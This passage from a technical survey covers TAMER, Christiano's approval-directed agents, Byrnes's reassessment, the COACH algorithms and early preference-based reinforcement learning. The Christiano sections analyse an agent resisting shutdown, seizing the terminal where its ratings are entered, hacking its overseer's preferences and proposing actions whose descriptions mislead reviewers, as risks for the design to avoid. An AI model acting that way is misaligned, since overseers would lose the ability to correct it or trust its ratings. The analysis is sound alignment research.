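A myopic agent has a grade for each move, which is little help once the move it favours is impossible. A far-sighted agent can use its reward model to find another route to the praise near the water. The numbers are small, and agents with different discount factors may have seen different parts of the maze during training. Still, the results illustrate a trade-off. *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes myopic agents as easier to design, but says the trainer has to micromanage them. MONA, a later safety method, also uses a short horizon, which puts a similar burden on the overseer.

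The far-sighted agent succeeded partly because the maze was small enough for it to recalculate the value of every cell. In larger tasks, a program usually has to concentrate on states near its current one. Knox and Stone tested such a planner in the endless maze with γ = 0.99. It took a median of 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the full planner. They suspected that praise was again the cause. Cells the planner had not yet considered kept their starting value of zero, so the agent kept returning to places where it had already earned praise, because they looked better. In a similar test with the 19 Mountain Car models, Knox and Stone found that making the task endless saved about 153 time steps per episode at γ = 0.99, but agents with γ above 0.9 still performed especially poorly.

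A final experiment, with 59 trainers, added a pit closer to the start than the water. In the original maze, trainers could punish every move so that the agent would hurry to end the task. With the pit, the agent could end it sooner by falling in. The full planner again did better when the task was endless. When the task ended at the pit or the water, the local planner was more successful than the full one, probably because it was worse at finding positive cycles. Ho and colleagues later saw broadly the same pattern, in which the programs best at maximising reward tended to be the hardest to teach.

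Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical applications, but they expected far-sighted agents to bring the greatest future gains if researchers could make them work in complex tasks.

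## Christiano's approval-directed agents

Knox and Stone set the discount factor to zero because it made agents easier to teach. Christiano arrived at a similar rule because he was worried about much more powerful machines. In 2014, most researchers who thought about the long-term risks of AI assumed that such machines would pursue goals, and asked how to give them the right ones. That December, Christiano proposed an alternative in *Approval directed agents*, a blog post that reported no experiments.

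### A rating that nobody has to give

Christiano names the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur could answer questions in ordinary English, a programmer could define the rating by asking Arthur how good Hugh would say an action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

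TAMER follows the same rule, but it predicts a key press that the trainer makes within about a second, while Arthur predicts a considered judgement that Hugh usually never makes.

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of their two abilities limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Hugh's ability to judge is what matters here, and it can exceed his ability to play, as it did for most of the Deep TAMER trainers.

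Christiano suggested several ways to raise the limit. The imagined Hugh can have more time than any real overseer, along with powerful computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also judge much smaller decisions. In chess, he might rate each choice of which line of play to examine next instead of rating moves. If Arthur made billions of these choices a second, each as Hugh would make it after long thought, it could play far better than Hugh. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, so that overseer and agent improve together. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes later work by Christiano and by Ajeya Cotra on chaining such agents in a hierarchy, which would make the approvals of the person at the top more accurate.

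In *Abstract approval-direction* (2015), Christiano explained how much the overseer, Hugh, would need to know. Suppose an agent has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the agent knows, not where it actually is. This is far easier than judging the whole future of the world, which an overseer would have to do to rate an agent's final goals. But it is still very hard if the agent has read and remembered more than any person could.

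### Mistakes that Hugh can correct

An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, since changing the goal would make the agent worse at achieving its current one. Arthur has no such goal to protect. In a situation nobody foresaw, it does what Hugh would approve of in that situation. The same applies to changes to its own design, so Arthur remains approval-directed only as long as Hugh would approve of that.

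Christiano's 2015 post applies this to an agent whose user tells it to switch off when it calculates that it could serve the user better by staying on. An agent that pursues a goal has a reason to resist, whereas Arthur switches off if Hugh would rate that action highest. Similarly, an agent that wants to learn its user's preferences might find that taking the user's brain apart is the most accurate method, but it needs little insight to predict that Hugh would rate this poorly.

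Christiano also expected approval-directed agents to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions after only a glance, Arthur's work becomes careless, but Hugh soon notices unless he has approved of actions that hide the problem. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from people who might correct it. The maze experiments offer some small-scale support, since generous praise did more harm to far-sighted agents than to myopic ones. However, the simulated frog could not influence its trainer, so the experiments did not test the hardest cases for Christiano's proposal, in which the agent has that influence.

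In *Act based agents*, Christiano extended the argument to agents that imitate their users and to agents that infer what their users want in the short term. He called all of these "act-based", because they work from people's preferences about what to do next. An agent with even a crude model of people would predict that users don't approve of actions that kill them. It would also tend to ask for instructions and avoid manipulating anyone, and people could then correct its remaining mistakes.

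According to Christiano, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a machine might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), get people's values slightly wrong, and kill the user as a result. Christiano replied that any person would find this a comically bad prediction of human approval, and that the real question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice. Another commenter, Ryan Carey, accepted that the argument might hold for the kinds of actions people normally take, but objected that an agent searching for the highest-scoring action may find an extreme one that nobody had thought of. Carey's objection is harder to answer, because Arthur always takes the highest-scoring action, and reward hacking usually begins with an action that scores well for a reason the designer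 missed.

### The bridge

Arthur is usually unsure what Hugh would say, so the way Hugh uses the rating scale affects how much risk Arthur takes. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose the only alternative is a safe but slow detour. The table compares three ways Hugh could rate the two actions.

| How Hugh rates | If the bridge would hold | If the bridge would collapse | Expected rating, crossing | Expected rating, detour |
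|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the other | Crossing 1, detour 0 | Crossing 0, detour 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| By the consequences | Crossing 1, detour 0.9 | Crossing −100, detour 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.9 |
| By what Arthur knew | Crossing 0, detour 1 | Crossing 0, detour 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Hugh only marks the best action, Arthur drives across, since crossing is 99 per cent likely to be best. The rating contains no information about how bad a collapse would be. If Hugh instead rates actions by their consequences, crossing is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, and Arthur takes the detour. With these numbers, any rating below −9 for a collapse would change the decision.

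A rating of −100 doesn't fit on a scale from 0 to 1. Hugh could rescale the ratings so that a collapse gets 0 and a safe crossing gets 1, but the detour would then have to get about 0.999. Crossing would have an expected rating of 0.99, so the decision would depend on a difference of less than one hundredth of the scale. A trainer with a "good" key and a "bad" key has no practical way to express a difference that small.

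Hugh can avoid such fine distinctions by judging the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, but then he has to understand what Arthur was thinking. Christiano recommended using both methods. He also suggested that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give the top rating to "consult the real Hugh", even when Arthur has correctly predicted Hugh's wishes. Arthur would then also ask in cases where it was wrongly confident.

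### Learning approval from examples

An English definition of approval works only if the machine shares our concepts, so Christiano also considered a version of Arthur that learns what approval means entirely from examples of Hugh's ratings, much as a TAMER agent does.

This Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of its observations and of approval\[T](a), the rating for action a at time step T. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected approval\[T], records its next observation and moves on to step T + 1. Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any step, and Arthur then updates its model. Like TAMER, Arthur maximises only the predicted rating for the current step and can keep acting when Hugh gives no feedback.

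Unlike a TAMER trainer, Hugh can rate actions that Arthur did not take, and he can rate old decisions. If an investment fails after several years, he can enter a low rating for the decision to make it. But Arthur therefore learns to predict the rating that someone will eventually enter for each decision, and that person might not be Hugh. Christiano felt less comfortable with this version than with the others and would not have used it where the stakes were high.

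Christiano nevertheless thought it much safer than AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises its total future reward. AIXI would have a reason to take control of its own reward signal, whereas Christiano wrote that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's ratings.

A commenter objected that this Arthur looked very much like AIXI with a horizon of one step. It might learn that seizing the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings would earn the highest possible rating. Christiano replied that a one-step agent would try this only if it could succeed within a single step. The commenter then asked what counts as a step when ratings can arrive late. A single action might cut off the terminal and start an attack that takes a long time to finish. Once in control, Arthur could enter a perfect rating for the action that began the attack.

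Christiano also made an argument that did not depend on the short horizon. An action affects its own rating because Hugh is rating that action instead of another, and it may also change how Hugh rates everything. One-step AIXI takes both effects into account, while Arthur considers only the first. Suppose Hugh would rate action X at 0.5 and action Y at 0.6, but taking X would make him raise every rating by 0.2. AIXI compares 0.7 for X with 0.6 for Y and takes X. Arthur compares the ratings that the same Hugh would give both actions. Y is 0.1 ahead whether or not Hugh has raised his ratings, so Arthur takes Y.

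The outcome is less clear if the action reverses Hugh's preferences. The following ratings illustrate a choice Christiano considered between doing nothing and hacking Hugh.

| | Rating for doing nothing | Rating for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hugh after the hack | 0 | 1 |

One-step AIXI compares 0.9 with 1 and hacks. Arthur doesn't know which Hugh will enter the ratings, because that depends on what Arthur itself is about to do. If it thinks it will hack with probability p, the expected ratings are

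doing nothing: 0.9(1 − p)

hacking: 0.1(1 − p) + p

Hacking is the better choice when p is above about 0.44. Arthur will therefore hack Hugh if it expects to, and otherwise leave him alone. Christiano accepted that this expectation could be self-fulfilling and said it was hard to know what would happen in practice. He put more trust in two other precautions. Designers could make each action too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control, and they could define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened.

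The commenter was right that a one-step horizon does not remove the incentive to take control of the rating channel. It rules out plans that benefit the agent only at later steps, but the agent can still benefit from an action that corrupts the rating of that same action. TAMER is vulnerable to this even with a discount factor of zero, because its trainers rate only what the agent has just done. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) later built on the idea of asking for feedback on an action other than the one the agent carries out.

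### Approval inside the agent

Christiano was more worried about how Arthur would reach its decisions. Arthur might run a calculation because it serves the goal of predicting Hugh's ratings accurately. Arthur would then be pursuing goals internally, even though it looked approval-directed from outside.

His answer was internal approval direction, in which Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. Suppose Hugh gives high ratings to some harmful actions because he doesn't understand them. An agent that simply maximises his ratings may find and take those actions. An internally approval-directed agent would not look for them, because Hugh would disapprove of the search. In the 2015 post's notation, V(a) is the overseer's rating for the final action a. A designer can either choose every internal decision to maximise V(a) or give each internal decision i its own rating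 function Vᵢ. Christiano preferred separate functions where feasible.

Approval can't guide every operation, because the computer must move numbers around in memory just to predict Hugh's approval. The lowest-level operations have to run without it. Several years later, a reader objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's errors down a level. One reply was that Hugh should be smarter than the process that proposes the actions. That would help, but the steps of a calculation can be harder to judge than the action they lead to, and nobody had built an agent of this kind to test the idea.

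In 2014 Christiano also doubted that programmers could produce approval-directed agents by searching through many possible programs and keeping those that behaved well. They would have few examples of approval and little control over how the agents worked internally, and an agent that earned approval in tests might behave differently elsewhere. He later changed his mind, writing in a note added to the post that powerful search of this sort, or stochastic gradient descent, could probably produce such agents. Gradient descent trains a neural network through many small corrections, like TAMER's updates to its weights. Christiano added that systems trained this way most resembled the version that learns from examples, which he had trusted least and now most needed to make safe.

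He then described a scheme that programmers could already have coded. The system usually acts without review, but occasionally it instead sends a description of its proposed action to a person, who scores it from −1 to 1 with help from other AI systems. Training adjusts the system to propose actions that would score well if a person reviewed them. The person scores a proposal before the action has any effect on the world, so the action's effects cannot alter the score. But a capable system might learn to propose actions whose descriptions distort the judgement of anyone who reads them. Christiano acknowledged this in 2015 and noted that some safety researchers considered it a reason to reject the whole approach.

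### Training an evaluator

Human review is expensive. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano considered how to train a system that answers questions. Engineers could collect human answers and train the system to copy them, but it would get no reward for a good answer that differed from the human one. It would also learn to guess at common-sense facts as a person would, when it should admit that it doesn't know. If people instead rate the system's own answers, they can reward any that work, but these answers change as the system learns, so people have to keep rating new ones.

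Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict the ratings while using its predictions to train the question-answering system. The evaluator is a reward model, like TAMER's Ĥ. TAMER uses its model to choose among a few actions, whereas Christiano's evaluator would be used to train a second system that has an enormous range of possible answers. He thought the idea was straightforward but expected that getting it to work well would be hard.

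He also suggested that the evaluator might choose the best of several answers instead of scoring each one. Suppose a rater gives an answer 0.8 early in training, when most other answers are nonsense, but 0.4 a month later, when the system has improved. The evaluator then has two contradictory labels for the same answer. A judgement that this answer was better than another could still hold. Ho and colleagues saw this rise in trainers' standards in their dog-training experiment.

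Christiano develops the idea in *Optimizing with comparisons*. When he imagined being the rater, he found it hard to say how good an action was without knowing what else the system could have done. He proposed a preference comparison C(a, a′), a number from −1 to 1 that is positive when a is better than a′. To train the system, a program draws two actions from it and adjusts the system so that the first would do better against the second. If the comparisons come from an underlying score V, so that C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), this training is the same as maximising V.

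People's preferences can also be circular, as when a rater prefers answer A to B, B to C and C to A, so that no answer is best. Christiano treated this as a game like rock-paper-scissors between two copies of the system. If training converges and the preferences are equally strong, the system gives each answer a third of the time. He considered this acceptable because no other answer would reliably do better.

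Comparisons that record only which action is better lose information about how much better it is. Christiano thought this was fine for most of the uses he had in mind, but it brings back the problem with the bridge. If Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold and compares crossing with the detour, crossing wins 99 times in 100 and has an average score of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the system learns to drive across. Hugh can avoid this by comparing the decisions based on what the system knew at the time. Christiano saw human feedback as the most important use for comparisons, and he and his colleagues tested them in the 2017 preference experiments.

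### Byrnes's reassessment

Christiano's plan for making the overseer strong enough became known as iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. A person works with several copies of an AI system to make better judgements than they could alone. Engineers then train a new system to match this assisted person's judgements, and repeat the process with copies of the new system. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that any of the algorithms proposed for this would work very well, but in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) he argues that the original aim may still be worth pursuing by other means.

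Byrnes starts from a comparison by Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. An agent that maximises the output of a scoring program has a reason to edit the program. Designers can remove that reason by having the agent evaluate its plans with the current program, which would normally give a low score to a plan to edit it. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's future evaluation has a reason to deceive or brainwash them. An approval-directed agent would evaluate its plans by the person's current judgement. In the hacking example, it would use only the top row of the table, where doing nothing scores 0.9 and hacking scores 0.1.

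Two problems remain. A capable AI system might consider billions or trillions of plans, far more than people could inspect. It would therefore need a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute's judgements might drift from the person's. The substitute would also be limited to what the person knows. If the system were inventing a new kind of nanotechnology, the substitute might not understand the plans at all. Christiano had identified much the same limit in 2014.

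Byrnes thinks human pride may be an example of approval direction. Suppose someone takes pride in being honest, partly because a person they admire values honesty. They want that person's approval, and a well-planned lie might win it, but imagining how the person would react to the lie puts them off. The imagined reaction affects the decision while they are still planning, even if they are sure nobody would find out.

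One commenter questioned how much this could prove. If very able people prefer mathematics to philosophy or long-term strategy because mathematical work is easier for others to check, human approval may run into the same limit as the AI version. The commenter also asked what would correct an imagined judge whose opinions had drifted away from what is good. Byrnes replied that the argument was only that if a few people sometimes act this way, a brain can do it, and researchers can study how. Byrnes also said that the post contained no plan for building a safe AI system.

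Another commenter thought Byrnes had dismissed IDA too quickly. GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had solved an open problem from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the commenter suggested that an argument that IDA could never produce very capable systems might also have ruled out that result. The result is a reason to be cautious about predicting that a method's capabilities will stay limited, but it is only indirect evidence for IDA because it doesn't test whether assisted overseers can keep up with the systems they judge. The same commenter asked what would happen if an AI system came to seek approval from other copies of itself instead of from people.

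The example of pride makes it more plausible that imagined disapproval can restrain a capable planner, but it doesn't show how reliable that restraint would be. Byrnes concedes that the proud person might lie anyway if other motives were strong enough. Christiano's Arthur was supposed to have no competing motives, and neither the example nor the replies explain how to build such an agent.

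## COACH: feedback that depends on what the learner already does

TAMER's designers and Christiano had both expected trainers' standards to rise as the learner improves. In earlier studies, people gave less reward as training went on, but fatigue could also explain that. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) distinguished the two explanations with an online experiment. They then built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm for learning from feedback that depends on the learner's current behavior.

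### The same step after three different histories

Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk taught a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told them that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed them what each looked like. Bad dogs walked straight across the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant gave feedback by setting a slider between −50 and 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

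Each dog made three scripted trips. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third every dog's behavior was "alright". The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of the third trip, which was the same step from the same tile in all three groups.

| First two trips | Group | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation | Test against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improving | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | p < 0.05, one-sided |
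| Alright | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good | Degrading | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | p < 0.05, one-sided |

The strongest evidence is the difference between the improving group and each of the others (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). The steady and degrading groups did not differ detectably from each other. Tiredness can't explain the difference between groups, because everyone had already watched two trips. The evidence that the improving group's mean was positive is weaker, since its test statistic of 1.71 would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. MacGlashan and colleagues also do not state how many people took part, and they measured only one step on one small map. The labels may have influenced people as much as the dogs' behaviour did.

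The preprint server arXiv has two different versions of the paper. The numbers in the table come from the text published at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning, which adds a simulation.

Later data also suggest that feedback depends on what the learner already does, though the evidence is less clear. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined ratings from 50 people who had watched agents learn three games. In the two games that required more exploration, people gave very different ratings to similar stretches of behaviour. Ji and Chen think that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. But lapses of attention would also make ratings inconsistent, and this was not a controlled comparison. To address the inconsistency, Ji and Chen compared ratings only within five-second windows, assuming that a person's standard barely changes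 in that time.

### Why advantage fits better

A fixed function of state and action, such as TAMER's H(s, a), can give the dog's step only one value. On average, the improving group gave the step positive feedback and the steady group gave it negative feedback. A program that fits such a function to both groups' feedback will learn a value somewhere in between, or one that follows whichever feedback came last.

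The advantage accounts for this difference because it depends on the agent's current policy. Suppose an agent can choose between three actions with Q values of 1, 5 and 10, and that these values stay the same when its policy in this state changes. If it always takes the worst action, V is 1 and the middle action has an advantage of 5 − 1 = +4. Once it has learned to take the best action, V is 10 and the middle action's advantage is 5 − 10 = −5.

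| The agent usually takes | V | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middle | Advantage of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 1 | 0 | +4 | +9 |
| Middle action | 5 | −4 | 0 | +5 |
| Best action | 10 | −9 | −5 | 0 |

Behaviour analysts teach animal trainers to give feedback much like this. Trainers learn to reward a large improvement more than a small one, and to reduce the reward as the animal adopts the new behaviour. They praise a halfway step only until the animal can do better.

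But the dog experiment fits this account imperfectly. If people had reported the advantage, the steady group should have given feedback of about zero, since their dog was doing what it always did. Instead, they gave the lowest mean feedback of the three groups, perhaps because they were annoyed that two trips of feedback had changed nothing. The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on the learner's behaviour than that feedback equals the advantage.

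### Putting the trainer in place of the critic

COACH adjusts the policy directly. The policy gives each action a probability π(s, a), which depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ. If ρ is the expected return from the start of the task, the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest is

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less. Researchers had proved this result, the policy gradient theorem, in 1999.

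At each step the agent sees the outcome of only one action, the one it took. Because it takes likely actions more often, they would count too heavily in a simple average. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for this, so each step supplies the estimate

Q(s, a) ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The program can also subtract V(s) from Q(s, a) without changing the average. The probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so their total cannot change:

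Σₐ ∇π(s, a) V(s) = V(s) ∇ Σₐ π(s, a) = V(s) ∇1 = 0

The advantage can therefore take the place of Q. Actor-critic algorithms learn two things, a policy (the actor) and an estimate of value (the critic), and use the critic to judge how much better or worse each step went than expected. This judgement is an estimate of the advantage. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback f instead:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

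If the agent with three actions starts by choosing at random, V is 16/3, or about 5.33, and a trainer who reports the exact advantage gives the best action 10 − 5.33 = +4.67. MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation used a step size of 0.05 and a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. With those settings, this one piece of feedback raises the best action's probability from 33.3 to 38.7 per cent.

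In COACH, positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. If the trainer gives no feedback, the policy doesn't change, which is what the trainer wants if the agent is already doing well. But COACH has no reward model, so it can't keep learning from predicted rewards once the trainer leaves.

The updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback on average equals Q(s, a) minus some number that depends only on the state. That number can be zero, or it can be V(s), in which case the average feedback is the advantage. The updates would therefore still lead to a local optimum if a harsh trainer took 20 points off every action in a state, provided each response affects only the action it judges. The steady group's −18.3 may reflect this kind of harshness. The researchers would have needed feedback on other actions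 from the same tile to find out.

This is still demanding for the trainer, who has to know how good an action is in the long run, given what this agent will do next. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers would have to "peer inside" the learner to know its policy exactly, and that in practice trainers estimate it by watching. The size of the feedback also matters. A trainer who presses the same key for a small improvement and a large one is not reporting the advantage, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

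### Delay and eligibility traces

People typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the behaviour they are judging. Real-time COACH, the version for fast-moving tasks, applies each response to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace e, a running total of past gradients that fade by a factor λ at every step:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

With λ = 0.95 and a decision every 33 milliseconds, an action from one second earlier keeps about a fifth of its original weight. With λ = 0.9999, an action from a minute earlier keeps 83 per cent, so one reward can strengthen a long sequence of behaviour. The program can keep several traces and let the trainer choose between them. *GUIDE* criticises real-time methods of this kind because matching feedback to past behaviour takes extensive tuning.

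In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that COACH can settle on the wrong policy if trainers give feedback other than the advantage. A trainer might report only the immediate reward of each step, or send 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other. COACH doesn't discount feedback that arrives later in a task, so Shah and colleagues argue that it behaves as though γ = 1. In their example, going right earns 10 at once, while going left earns 4 and then 10. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so right is better whenever γ is below 0.6, yet COACH would learn to go left. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges for both of these kinds of feedback and for the advantage, assuming a perfectly consistent trainer.

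### Three algorithms with three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues also used simulated trainers to compare COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in an 8-by-5 grid, where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a row of forbidden cells. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden cells | Learned the task | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
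| Action grades: as above, with +1 for each correct move | Poor, because it avoided finishing | Best | Nearly as good as TAMER |
| Advantage of the current policy | Poor for most of training; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Q-learning fails with action grades because of the positive cycle that Knox and Stone had found in the maze. TAMER's failure with the advantage is harder to interpret, because the paper gives the simplified TAMER's update as αf, without subtracting the current prediction. A program with that rule adds up feedback, whereas Knox and Stone's TAMER learns to predict it. Shah and colleagues included the subtraction, and TAMER still had difficulty with advantage feedback in their 10-by-10 grid. Both simulations computed feedback by formula, so they test what happens if people report the advantage, but not whether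 people do report it.

### The TurtleBot study

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a physical robot, a TurtleBot with a wheeled base and a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right, or do nothing. The researchers designed image features to detect a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. One of them trained the robot with a Nintendo Wii controller, sending +1, +4 or −1. The +4 used the long trace and the other two used the short one.

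The trainer taught three simple behaviours directly. In "push–pull", the robot approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near. In "hide", it turned away from a distant ball and backed away from a near one. In "ball following", it went to the ball.

The other two behaviours combined simpler ones. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then taught the same with the cylinder. With both objects in the room, the robot was supposed to travel back and forth between them. For "cylinder navigation", the trainer borrowed a method from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave a single +4 feedback to reinforce the whole approach.

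COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes including the time to check the result. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed on both combined ones. While learning about one object, it forgot some of what it had learned about the other, and in "alternate" it drifted off course when it was time to return to the ball. It also could not credit one reward to a long sequence of actions, which the lure method required.

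MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the way TAMER treats each reward as a sample of the action's true value. Suppose TAMER predicts 6 for "stay" after a burst of rapid rewards and 3 for "forward". The robot stays, and the trainer rewards it once with +1. With a step size of 0.7, the new prediction for "stay" is

6 + 0.7 × (1 − 6) = 2.5

which is below 3, so the robot drives forward. The reward has taught it to stop doing what the trainer praised. The researchers produced this reversal on the robot itself. They had taught it to stay when it saw the ball and go forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view it stayed, and after one reward for staying it moved forward. In COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

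The step size of 0.7 makes the effect easy to see. With a step size of 0.01, the upper end of the usual range in the early TAMER experiments, "stay" would fall below 3 only after 92 such rewards. Slower learning would preserve old behaviour for longer, but the trainer would also wait longer for new behaviour to appear.

The study demonstrates a weakness in TAMER but gives little evidence of how often ordinary trainers would run into it. The only trainer was an author who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, a style that suits COACH. The results are qualitative, with no count of repeated runs. TAMER might have fared better with a trainer who rewarded every correct action equally, as it did with action grades in the simulation.

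### Another algorithm called COACH

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar had already used the name COACH in 2015 for an unrelated algorithm, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. Its trainer tells the learner how to change an action instead of how good the action was. If a simulated car steers too little, the trainer signals "more" (h = 1), and if it steers too much, "less" (h = −1). In Knox and Stone's terms, this is closer to advice than to evaluative feedback.

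*Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (Wout, Scholten and colleagues, 2019) describes how COACH learns. The designer sets a correction size e, and each signal h (+1 for "more", −1 for "less") moves the policy towards the current action plus h × e. The program also learns to predict the trainer's next correction in each state, H(s), and sets its step size to |H(s)| + c, where c is a small constant. If the trainer keeps signalling "more", the prediction approaches 1 and the policy changes quickly. If the signals alternate, the action is probably close to right, and the prediction stays near 0, so the changes become small. Unlike TAMER, COACH uses its predictions of feedback only to decide how fast to learn.

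### Deep COACH in Minecraft

The TurtleBot's features had to be designed by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced them with a neural network that worked from screen images of the video game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, the first part of the network learned to compress images before people gave feedback, and only a small network learned from that feedback. The first part was trained on 10,000 images of random play.

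Deep COACH stores up to ten steps of behaviour with each piece of feedback and reuses them in later updates. Because the policy keeps changing, the program gives a stored action more weight if the current policy is more likely to take it than the old one was, and less if it is less likely. An extra term keeps the probabilities of the actions close together, so a few pieces of feedback can change which action is most likely.

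The agent always takes the most probable action, because random choices would make its behaviour hard for a trainer to understand. The theory behind the stored-feedback updates requires random choices, but Arumugam and colleagues deliberately departed from it to make training easier for people.

Deep COACH learned two tasks in a 10-by-10 Minecraft room. In one, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle, and in the other it had to keep circling the room clockwise. Two of the paper's authors slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed and taught the agent each task in 10 to 15 minutes, using fewer than 100 feedback signals.

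Both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER soon reached the gold block reliably, although Deep TAMER needed many signals before its behaviour began to change. The original COACH, using the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck repeating one action whatever the trainer did. On the circling task, only Deep COACH learned to patrol steadily. It occasionally cut across the middle of the room but nearly always recovered. Deep TAMER stopped often as it circled, and in some trials it permanently lost the behaviour.

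The comparison uses five runs of the first task and three of the second, with settings the researchers tuned informally. The trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, as the advantage account predicts, but they already believed that account. Arumugam and colleagues left tests with non-experts to later work. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) extended Deep COACH to learn from feedback that is up to 40 per cent wrong, given a small set of correct examples. It also left a study with human participants to later work.

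## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017

COACH learns only while a trainer is sending feedback. That is practical for a robot that can learn to follow a ball in two minutes, but a program that learns an Atari game from the screen may need thousands of hours of play, and nobody can watch all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to judge only a small part of the agent's experience, by comparing pairs of short video clips. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent learned from the rewards the model predicted. The researchers worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Christiano had earlier proposed approval-directed agents.

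### Earlier methods that used preferences

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) used comparisons to train robots intended for swarms. The desired behaviour belongs to the swarm as a whole, so an expert can't easily write a reward function for one robot or demonstrate what it should do.

The robot made a complete attempt at the task, the expert ranked it against earlier attempts, and the program fitted a score to the rankings. The score was a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spent in different sensor and motor states. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after showing the expert an average of 39 attempts, compared with 140 for a search that used the expert's rankings without learning a score.

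*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had the program choose which attempt to show next by estimating how much the expert's answer would help it find a good policy. On Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment, the program needed about 15 rankings to match a method that started from an expert's demonstration. In the same year, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli) replaced complete attempts with pairs of short runs from the same starting state, often only ten time steps long. On Mountain Car, the agent learned as much from 50 carefully chosen pairs as from more than 500 random ones.

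People also make mistakes when they compare. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) built an estimate of the user's reliability into the program. When the program underestimated the reliability of a simulated user in a grid world, that user unexpectedly made more mistakes, because the program learned more slowly and kept showing poor attempts that were hard to tell apart.

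In nearly all of these experiments, a program stood in for the expert. The tasks were small, and the learned scores were simple. Wilson and colleagues needed to be able to start the agent in any state, and they assumed that the expert preferred whichever run was closer to some target policy. Akrour and colleagues had experts assess whole attempts, which takes longer than watching a clip. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

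### Three processes running at once

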